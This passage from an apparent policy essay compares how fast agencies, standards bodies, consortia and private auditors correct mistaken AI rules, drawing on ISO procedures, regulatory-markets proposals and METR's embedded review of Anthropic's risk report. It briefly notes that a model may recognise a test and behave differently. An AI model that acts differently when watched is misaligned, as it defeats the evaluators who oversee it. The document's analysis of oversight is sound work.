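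Trump's reason was that "super" is more accurate than "artificial", which is a preference about wording, not evidence about risk. By the next day NIST had changed the title of its main AI page, which it has run since 2017, to *Super intelligence*. But ten weeks after the order, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies still wrote "AI". Even a one-word change takes time to reach practice inside a government that answers to the person who ordered it.

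Meanwhile, NIST has continued to do work that responds to evidence. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft on attacks that manipulate or corrupt AI systems, focusing on AI agents. Its staff had reviewed the research and consulted experts, and they wrote the draft in the new vocabulary. A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported what more than 400 participants had said in May about handling AI incidents, including harm from a system's unintended actions. The AI Action Plan had prompted that work, so the same political document led to both evidence-gathering and a list of forbidden topics. Fifteen months after the plan, the work had produced a list of guidelines that need updating, but NIST had not yet updated them.

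Withdrawing guidance has taken days in these cases, while replacing it has taken from ten weeks to more than a year. Like a sunset clause, withdrawal corrects only rules that are too strict. For any other mistake, the agency has to write a replacement.

If a government deliberately adopts a mistaken rule, the mistake is also likely to last as long as the government does, because the people who would have to accept the evidence against the rule are the ones who chose it. Suppose new evidence overturns a piece of guidance once a year on average and the agency takes three months to correct it, so the guidance is wrong 20% of the time. If a new government then imposes an error and keeps it for a four-year term, the guidance is wrong about 60% of the time over that term and the next. That is not much better than the 72% for a rule that takes as long to correct as Colorado's did.

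Withdrawing guidance does less damage when the guidance rests on a statute. Most of Biden's order rested on the president's own authority, and little of it outlived his presidency. The ban on job discrimination survived the withdrawal of the guidance that explained it, and NIST has a framework to revise because Congress asked for one in a 2020 law. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act also rest on a statute. Congress could also require an agency to publish its evidence whenever it withdraws guidance. A new government could still withdraw guidance, but it would have to explain what it had learned, and an honest correction would take a few weeks longer.

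## The case for industry standards bodies

A new government can withdraw agency guidance within days, but no single government controls ISO or the other international standards bodies. Many of the experts who write their standards work for the companies that build the technology, so they should be among the first to learn that a rule no longer makes sense.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that voluntary standards, which companies, academics and civil society groups agree on through an open process, are the best form of AI governance anyone is likely to achieve. They call this a "second-best" argument. An ideal regime would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but those qualities conflict, since the procedures that keep rule-makers accountable also slow them down. Mueller and Yoo compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, to avoid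 rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal, a mistake the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy". They say little about agency guidance or private audits, so they do not show that standards would do better than either.

Supporters of standards bodies argue that they adapt quickly, which would shorten every part of the correction lag. Regulators tend to hear about technical developments long after laboratories do, so a standards committee should detect mistakes sooner. It should also revise a text faster, because it needs no legal authority to reopen one and does not face the lawsuits that follow agency rules. Companies can also switch to a better standard as soon as one exists, without waiting for a regulator. For example, many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had more range and speed.

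The evidence that standards bodies correct mistaken rules faster is weaker than the argument for it. Mueller and Yoo mostly describe regulators falling behind. EU lawmakers had to rework their draft AI Act after ChatGPT came out, and within months of the veto of SB 1047, a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, cast doubt on the bill's computing threshold. But Mueller and Yoo do not measure how long any standards body took to revise a standard, and they concede that these bodies have some of the same delays because they need to keep their process legitimate.

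### From proposal to publication

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through the committee SC 42. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 voting countries, more than 800 experts and 61 active projects. Only countries vote, each through its national standards body, such as the British Standards Institution, and a company that wants a say has to work through that body.

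ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their common Directives, which took effect on 5 October 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Official time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start. Two-thirds must agree, and in a large committee at least five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No fixed time |
| Committee | Countries comment, and the group redrafts until the chair judges that there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
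| Enquiry | Countries vote on the draft and can still ask for technical changes | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Countries vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

A draft passes the enquiry and approval votes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's full members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

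The comment and voting periods add up to 38 weeks if one committee draft is enough. The gaps between them can together take longer. Once the countries agree on a committee draft, the secretariat has 16 weeks to submit it for the enquiry vote and another 16 after the vote to prepare the final text. The central office then has 12 weeks to send it out. If everyone uses the full allowance, publication comes 68 weeks after the countries agreed on the draft. A project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months is cancelled, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year. ISO (2026) told its members that this single limit replaces several separate development tracks.

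Nobody can make a technical change after the final draft has gone out. If a country notices a mistake at that point, it can vote against the whole text or submit a comment, which the office files for the next review.

### Changing a finished standard

A committee can start a revision whenever it thinks one is necessary, without a proposal ballot. The new text still goes through the other stages, as does an amendment that changes only one part. A small correction that nobody opposes can move faster, because the chair can drop the committee stage and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. This takes about four months plus drafting, which compares well with the time needed to correct most binding rules.

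Some seemingly faster procedures cannot fix a mistaken rule. A "correction" covers only errors and ambiguities introduced by accident, and ISO/IEC forbid using one to update outdated content. A "clarification" answers an urgent question within four weeks but cannot alter a requirement. A committee can also publish a provisional text, called a Publicly Available Specification, after an eight-week vote by simple majority. That text may not conflict with an existing international standard, so it is better suited to covering a new subject than to fixing a mistake in an existing standard.

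Even if nobody asks for a revision, the committee has to review the standard by its "stability date", which is at most five years away for a first edition. If it confirms the text, it can set the next date up to 12 years ahead. The committee can bring the date forward only if someone persuades it to.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the arrival of ChatGPT

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. Work on it began on 26 August 2020, the public draft came out on 9 November 2022 and the standard was published on 18 December 2023, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an entry in the AI Standards Hub database run by the UK's Alan Turing Institute. The process took almost 40 months. Under today's official periods, voting and comments would take only about a fifth of that time.

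OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the draft came out, and Britain's comment period closed about a month later. The timing may not have harmed the standard much, because its requirements concern how an organisation runs itself. Like a broad statutory duty, they probably stay valid for longer than a test for a particular kind of model would. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the working group responsible for 42001 has put "assessment of possible revision" of its existing standards on its 36-month list, which means a decision by about 2028. If the committee then confirmed 42001 unchanged for the longest period allowed, the 2023 text could stand until 2040.

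ChatGPT did expose a gap in another of the committee's standards. ISO/IEC (2022) published ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic terms of AI, on 19 July 2022 without terms for generative AI. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a German catalogue entry, shows that work on an amendment to add them began on 24 May 2024. In the European record, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the enquiry on the amendment closed in November 2025 and publication is planned for 17 March 2027. On that schedule, the amendment will appear in Europe more than four years after ChatGPT's release, although the international version may appear sooner.

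The committee may have seen no urgency, since a missing definition does less harm than a bad safety test. Still, the case weakens the argument that regulators are slower than standards bodies. The EU's lawmakers gave final approval to the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models, three days before the amendment project began. Their task was easier because their text was unfinished, while the committee had to reopen a published one.

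### Consortia that vote for themselves

In an industry consortium, companies join directly and cast their own votes. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers of web security certificates and browser makers agree on common rules, can pass an amendment in weeks. AI consortia include the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes technical standards for showing where a piece of media came from, and the Frontier Model Forum, a small group of leading AI companies that develops safety practices for advanced models.

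Consortia save more time in reaching agreement than in voting. They have fewer members, the members have similar expertise, and no national body has to settle its position first. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew tired of "endless philosophical rat holes" at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone can take part. He and several browser developers set up the World Wide Web Consortium instead. Mueller and Yoo take this as a sign that, because participants can leave, standards bodies have to stay responsive.

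Participants can also leave for a body that will give them weaker rules. Mueller and Yoo think public criticism and the threat of regulation would deter most companies from doing so, though this depends on a government willing to regulate. A consortium is also likely to be slow to notice lax rules, because the people those rules harm usually don't take part in it.

Governments are also less willing to give a consortium's text legal force. Under EU law, only three recognised European bodies, none of them a consortium, can write harmonised standards. A consortium can offer its text to ISO and IEC, which in October 2026 introduced a single process for adopting outside documents. But the consortium's later corrections do not automatically carry over to the version ISO has adopted.

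### When a law names one edition

The same thing happens when a law cites a standard. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", covers only the edition it names. US federal regulations may incorporate only the edition that the government has approved. In the EU, companies are presumed to comply if they follow the edition listed in the Official Journal. If the standards body publishes a better edition, the law still relies on the old one until someone updates the regulation or the list. In the meantime, only the old edition gives companies legal protection, so a cautious company will keep following it.

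Some workplace safety rules have gone unchanged for half a century. In 1971 OSHA adopted limits on chemical exposure, taking most of them from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. The association has kept revising its list, but most of the legal limits are still the old ones. OSHA tried to update several hundred of them at once in 1989, but a court threw out the whole rule in 1992.

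Suppose researchers publish evidence against a clause in a standard that a law relies on. This table shows how the lags add up, using illustrative durations in months.

| Step | ISO-style committee, dated reference | Consortium, dated reference | Consortium, undated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standards body accepts the evidence | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| It agrees and publishes a new edition | 30 | 2 | 2 |
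| Officials update the legal reference | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Companies change what they do | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Correction lag | 54 | 22 | 10 |
| Share of time under a wrong rule, if evidence overturns it after a year on average | 82% | 65% | 45% |

Replacing the committee with a consortium saves 32 months, but the official update makes up more than half of the remaining lag. Even if the consortium voted overnight, companies would wait 20 months. If the edition is written into a statute and the legislature needs two years to amend it, as Colorado's did, the lag in both dated columns grows by another year.

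Officials can save some of this time by checking a new edition while the committee is still working on it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the European Commission planned to assess drafts of the AI Act's standards before their public enquiry. Even adopting a finished text can be slow. Slovenia's standards institute published the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 on 7 May 2026, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026), more than 28 months after the international version, and still with the 2023 text. The European version does not give companies a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the European committee is writing a separate quality-management standard for that purpose.

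An undated reference to a standard lets a law pick up new editions without a wait. Colorado's 2024 AI Act referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework and to ISO/IEC 42001 without a year. But undated references also let people outside the legislature change what the law requires, and those people can loosen it as easily as tighten it. Colorado's law would have adopted whatever NIST produced after the White House told it which topics to remove. A reasonable compromise would let each new edition take effect automatically unless the agency objects within, say, 60 days.

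### Slow consensus and large companies

Consensus gets harder as committees grow. The number of countries taking part in SC 42 rose by about 15% in a year, and its business plan lists "call fatigue" among the problems of growth. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* quotes David Bell of the British Standards Institution, who told a 2026 conference that AI is "testing the system like nothing else ever has". Committees could settle disputes by majority vote or shorten comment periods, but Mueller and Yoo warn that majority votes would leave minorities feeling overruled and shorter comment periods would shut out groups that cannot respond quickly.

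Critics also object that large companies dominate the committees. These companies employ full-time standards specialists who read every proposal and submit many of their own, which few charities or universities can afford. A big company may even support an expensive requirement because smaller rivals will struggle to meet it. Mueller and Yoo reply that money buys influence over regulators too, and that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and app builders want different things. Both points are fair, but they are less reassuring when a rule is too lax, because few of these companies would gain from stricter duties on the whole industry.

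The definition of consensus adds to the problem. In Mueller and Yoo's example, civil society groups make up 15% of the participants, and most of them object to a draft that nearly everyone else supports. The body could still declare consensus after a genuine attempt to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants instead. That would protect the minority when a committee wants to weaken a standard, but it would also let industry block any correction that makes one stricter.

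### First standards that last too long

Standards can come too early as well as too late. In the 1980s ISO planned a complete set of computer networking standards, called OSI, before engineers had tested much of it in practice. Many governments backed it, but it proved far more complex than anyone needed. The IETF approved protocols only after seeing them work, and its protocols became the basis of the internet. Mueller and Yoo conclude that standards bodies should weigh speed against effectiveness, even when under pressure to publish.

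Engineers could abandon OSI because they were free to ignore it and had an alternative. Leaving ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder. In July 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1 published rules for the auditors who certify companies against it, and guidance on implementing it is in development. If the committee decided that a management system was the wrong approach, it would have to replace those texts too, and companies would have paid for certificates they no longer needed.

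### Products that change after sale

Current methods also work best for a product that stays the same after it is sold. AI agents can adapt after release, and they act through other companies' tools. Nannini and colleagues describe how this makes the AI Act hard to apply, because the Act assumes a distinct product with stable risks and fixed roles for each party. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

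SC 42's plans reflect the difficulty. The committee lists a standard for testing machine-learning systems that do not learn continuously as a 36-month task, and one for systems that keep learning as a task for five years or more from now. A good test may not exist yet, and faster voting would not produce one.

Nannini and colleagues also report that researchers classified the main attacks on AI agents too late for the drafting of the AI Act's cybersecurity standard, whose working documents did not yet reflect the findings. Being close to the technology did not help the committee much here, because it had to draft to a timetable while evidence was still coming in from elsewhere.

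Supporters can answer that a management standard such as 42001 avoids the problem because it requires an organisation to keep improving its controls however much its products change. This is true, but a company can run an orderly management system around a product that nobody knows how to test. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, made the related complaint at the 2026 conference that standards describe good performance without explaining how to measure it.

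### Who fills the gap

While a standards committee delays, companies still have to comply with the law, and Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that they write the standard themselves. A law might require a system to be accurate and fair without setting an acceptable error rate. If no standard sets one either, as happened when the EU's standards body missed its August 2025 deadline, the provider picks a figure and documents why it is adequate. When a case later reaches a court or regulator, that document may be the only detailed account of what the law requires, and the system can end up being judged by the figure its provider chose.

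The article finds the same pattern in US hiring law. Federal guidelines from 1978 explain how employers should check their selection tests for discrimination, but they were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind. Nobody has written an equivalent for machine learning, so companies that run AI hiring tools work out the details themselves. The article also cites the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. Just Security argues that without a published limit on errors, nothing forced the authority to correct the system before the harm built up. But a limit would have helped only if somebody had measured the system against it, and the authority's harsh reading of the benefits law caused much of the harm.

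The correction lag depends mainly on who can see the mistake. Anyone who buys a published standard can criticise it, although the price of 42001, 199 Swiss francs, discourages some people. Outsiders usually cannot see an error rate in a provider's private files, so evidence against it may not become public until someone is hurt. The provider could change the figure in an afternoon, but it has little reason to make it stricter. The drawback of waiting for proven methods is that these private choices stay in place for longer. A committee could reduce this problem by publishing a provisional specification, which would expire within six years and give outsiders something to criticise in the meantime.

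## The case for private auditors and certifiers

Supporters of private auditing want an outsider to examine a company's internal evidence about its error rates. An auditor should also be able to correct a mistaken rule sooner than any committee or agency, because it can rewrite its checklist without a ballot, comment period or legislative vote. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

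### Oversight for sale

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the most developed scheme. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Standards bodies have more of that skill, but Hadfield and Clark do not want engineers to settle political questions such as which hiring practices are fair, so they would divide the work of regulation.

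1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number (an accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle (no hiring tool that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage).
2. Private firms, some for profit and some not, devise ways to make companies achieve that outcome. Each firm has to convince the government that its method works before it gets a licence.
3. Every company in the field has to buy oversight from one of the licensed firms. It can choose which one, and it can switch.
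4. The government keeps measuring the outcomes, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a firm whose clients fall short.

Private firms could correct a chatbot test faster than a government committee. China's standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. If researchers find a way of phrasing requests that the bank misses, a committee has to amend the standard. Hadfield and Clark describe a market for "red-teaming" firms, which attack a model to find its flaws. The government would ask each firm to show that its approval justifies high confidence that a model cannot help terrorists make biological weapons, and a group of experts would judge what counts as high confidence. A firm that learned of a new attack could add it to its tests the next day.

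Hadfield and Clark expect competition to push firms to look for such improvements. A firm that finds a cheaper test takes customers from the others, so investors have a reason to fund research into oversight, which Hadfield and Clark think governments do badly. Engineers could leave a developer and sell their knowledge of its systems to a regulator. Companies and officials may prefer not to notice that AI has made an old rule useless, but an entrepreneur who notices could sell a replacement.

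Private firms would also use different methods at the same time. In an example about face recognition, seven firms use three methods between them: some check the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one puts cases before a human panel. If new evidence discredited one method, clients of the firms using it could move to a firm that already used another.

Competition among private regulators corrects rules that are too strict better than rules that are too lax. Companies choose a regulator by cost and convenience, so a regulator gains customers by dropping a requirement that is needlessly strict or impossible to meet, but not by tightening one that is too lax. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lax regulators by measuring outcomes. This is feasible for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but nobody can count the biological attacks that a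 model almost made possible. For the gravest risks, officials would again have to judge methods instead of outcomes, despite the shortage of expertise that the scheme was meant to get around.

Hadfield and Clark concede much of this. They say governments would still need their own experts, and that a field with only two or three developers could not support competing regulators, which is a problem for frontier AI. They also warn that the scheme fails if governments neglect the overseers, as they did with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Their other example is the FAA, which relied heavily on Boeing to certify Boeing's own aircraft. Government inspectors repeatedly reported that the FAA's oversight was inadequate before two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

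### What legislators have passed so far

US legislators have begun with a milder version, in which "independent verification organisations" assess AI systems. Virginia moved first, when Governor Abigail Spanberger signed two bills on the subject on 13 April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification*. The bills only told the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a verification scheme was feasible and, if it favoured one, whether to license the organisations. The text on the Virginia Legislative Information System set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the commission's report.

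California went further with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessors and became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Two months later the governor's experts were still recommending mandatory independent testing, so SB 813 evidently does not require developers to buy an assessment.

Illinois will require some organisations to have independent audits of their AI safety measures, but only from 2028, according to *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (Rieben, 2026), a post on an audit firm's blog. Members of the US House released a draft on 4 June 2026 that would require verification organisations to hold a licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) lists the draft as still under deliberation.

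No state yet has a working market of the kind Hadfield and Clark describe, so nobody can measure how quickly one corrects a mistake, and the claim that competition speeds up correction remains a prediction.

### A certificate with a timetable

Private certification does not need to wait for a licensing law. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and companies can show business customers that they meet it. arc42's *AIUC-1* compares its role to that of SOC 2, the audit report that many technology suppliers use to show that they protect customers' data. AIUC-1's owner updates the standard every quarter. According to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, the update of 15 April 2026 added or changed 14 requirements and 23 controls, which are the measures that satisfy a requirement. The changes put more emphasis on whether an agent uses approved tools, proves its identity and logs its actions. ISO's committee,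 by contrast, has given itself until about 2028 to decide whether to revise ISO/IEC 42001.

A regular timetable does not show that the changes fix errors, since 37 new or altered items could be corrections or additions. arc42 also cautions that one small company runs AIUC-1 as a commercial venture. That is why it can change the standard so quickly, but it could loosen a requirement just as quickly if customers complained.

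The longer delay probably comes from certificates that companies already hold. Suppose the owner takes two months to accept the evidence against a requirement and draft a replacement, which then waits an average of six weeks for the next quarterly update. If certificates last a year, the average client has another six months before its next audit, so the correction takes nine and a half months to reach it. If evidence overturns the requirement once a year on average, the client follows a wrong rule 44% of the time. Re-auditing every client within a month of each change would cut the lag to four and a half months and the share to 27%. These durations are illustrative, but under almost any plausible figures, waiting for renewal adds more delay than drafting.

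### Seeing the evidence first

Supporters of auditing also argue that an auditor who works inside a company can see evidence of a mistake before any other outsider. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests AI models for safety, makes this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, a post of 29 September 2026. It says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests miss what a model does while the company is using it internally, and they reveal little about the company's own monitoring and procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Apollo adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the hack of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

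Apollo has an interest here, since it hopes to do this work. The argument is still sound, but an embedded auditor mostly shortens the period before the correction lag begins, when only staff know about a problem. The terms of publication matter as much as the access, because if the auditor cannot publish, the public learns of the problem no sooner, although the auditor may improve its own tests.

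Two large developers have accepted embedded evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun doing so with a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

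The terms differ a good deal. The first row of the table shows the terms METR worked under until recently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October, after the new terms came out, but METR had agreed to do the review under the old ones.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
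| METR at Anthropic, old terms | For the October review, only the company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part. It did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced 15 October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No veto. Anthropic can redact some non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
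| OpenAI's four assessors, announced mid-November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Under OpenAI's terms, a delay postpones the public evidence itself, so it would not show up in the correction lag at all.

### The August risk report

METR's work at Anthropic is the best dated example of what an embedded auditor can correct. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to treat the risk differently once AI-accelerated progress reaches a set threshold.

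*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central figure was a speed-up of just under two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

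METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

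The main measure, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

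METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published that day, concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in current models, so it did not fully adopt METR's view. METR's report may not have been the only reason for the change, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits. Still, the change came about three months after the public understatement, and none of the statutes,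 guidelines or ISO standards discussed so far has changed nearly as quickly.

This had happened once before, when METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report. By 8 May, METR had published both its original review and an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report's text.

In both cases METR was correcting a company's claim about itself. In November it disputed whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, and the threshold itself did not change. A claim is much easier to change than a rule because nobody else has to adjust. If METR had concluded that the threshold was in the wrong place, Anthropic could have moved it, since the policy is its own, but METR could not have required the change.

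Outsiders also had to take much of the finding on trust. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The reason is good, but the redactions prevent outside experts from checking whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A mistake by an embedded auditor may therefore take longer to correct than one in a published standard.

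*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) had already argued on 16 September that it is not. METR shares a research centre with staff of AI laboratories, and some of its people are close friends of theirs. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR's willingness to contradict its host in November is evidence against the concern about independence, but not the concern about authority, because Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

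### Findings that expire

An accurate audit can become wrong within a few months, even if nobody has made a mistake. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit counts for up to a year. The one-year limit is based on the assumption that the tool stays much the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), published in November, tested that assumption by running the same fairness audit three times in 13 months.

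In the test, an imaginary investment fund asked a language model whether to back a startup and with how much money. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, which signaled gender and origin, and university changed. Each run covered 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 requests. Facchini tested models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 14 September 2025. The second round, exactly a year later, added an Anthropic model, and the third, in October 2026, added five pitches. The three rounds totaled 248,400 requests.

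After a year, three of the four original models were unavailable. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed. In 2025 it favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations in the amount invested, and a year later by 0.37. It had also favoured French names over white American ones by 0.30, but that preference had disappeared. Taken together, the changes in nine such effects were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. Five weeks later the university effect was almost the same, at 0.38.

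In all sixteen runs on the main pitch, every model still favoured elite universities. Facchini concludes that the bias is common to language models as a class, whereas an audit result applies to one model on one date.

Replacing a model can make an auditor's criteria outdated as well as its findings. When DeepSeek replaced its model, the gap between founders from elite and other universities in the share funded rose from 7 percentage points to 33, while the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. A certifier that checked only the amounts would have recorded progress.

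Companies that buy an audit cannot predict when the model will change, because its provider decides. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six providers and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. The stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months for the models in the study and gave three. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and from 8 October sent requests for it to a newer model. A one-year certificate issued on the release date for a tool built on gemini-3.7-flash would have described the wrong model for about 85% of its term.

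The study's 2025 data do not record which model answered, so Facchini can show that responses under the same model name changed but not why. Three of the four comparisons between an old model and its successor span a year, so Facchini cannot separate the effect of changing models from changes over time. Facchini also worked out the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. But providers list the retirements and redirects on their own websites, and these alone are enough to undermine an annual audit.

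Facchini proposes auditing a provider's successive models as a class, having every response state which model produced it, and repeating an audit whenever the model changes. Repeating audits would shorten the correction lag most, but it needs the provider's cooperation, since the employer who pays for the audit may not know that the model has changed.

### Who pays, and who checks the auditor

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose independent reviews of leading developers, based on deep access to confidential information. They warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, so each one should state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when they are no longer met. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger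 another review, and software would monitor the parts that change daily.

They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much they can learn from a given audit. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and current practice reaches only this level. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. METR's long stay at Anthropic in the autumn came after this assessment, so current practice may now be somewhat better.

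Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could fail in two ways. The first is that it "devolves into a checkbox exercise" or falls behind the industry, with auditors working through criteria that no longer matter. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. The second is opinion shopping, where a company approaches several auditors and hires the one most likely to approve. To limit this, they propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

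Opinion shopping affects how fast certifiers correct mistaken rules because it influences which mistakes survive. Companies complain about strict rules but not lax ones, and an auditor who depends on their fees has a reason to listen. Europe's notified bodies also depend on client fees, and one certified the maker of PIP breast implants while it was using industrial silicone.

METR avoids the problem by accepting free use of Anthropic's models for its work but no payment. This suits a small nonprofit with donors, but it would be hard to extend to every company that needs an audit, and donors have interests too. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

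In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists ran an experiment with the auditors who check factories for pollution. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and re-checked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a model, so re-checking might work less well for AI, but assigning auditors and pooling the fees would be just as practical.

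Brundage and colleagues recommend that the pool be run by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government. They hope it would still innovate at the pace of the private sector.

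Accounting suggests that audit rules can be slow to change under a public overseer. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's existing auditing standards as "interim" rules, and it was still replacing some of them in 2024. Old rules may do less harm in accounting than in AI, because accounting changes slowly. But if a public overseer has to approve criteria before AI auditors can use them, private auditing loses its main advantage, speed. It would be better to let auditors change their tests freely, while the overseer re-checks a sample of audits and approves only the rules on independence, which rarely need to change.

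Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing and would gain from compulsory audits, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company. But rules against opinion shopping would also apply to those organisations.

### The law behind the checklist

Auditors cannot change a statute, however they are paid. If a law sets the wrong threshold, a good auditor can say so publicly, which starts the correction process sooner, but must keep applying the threshold until the legislature changes it.

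Hadfield and Clark's answer resembles agency guidance under a broad duty, except that a private firm keeps the details up to date. The gain could be considerable. Suppose new evidence overturns the outcome required by statute once every ten years on average, and the legislature takes two and a half years to replace it, roughly as long as Colorado's took. Suppose also that the auditor's test for that outcome goes wrong once a year and the auditor corrects it in three months. The outcome and the test would each be wrong 20% of the time, and if the errors are independent, at least one would be wrong 36% of the time. If the statute also contained the test, that figure would be about 73%.

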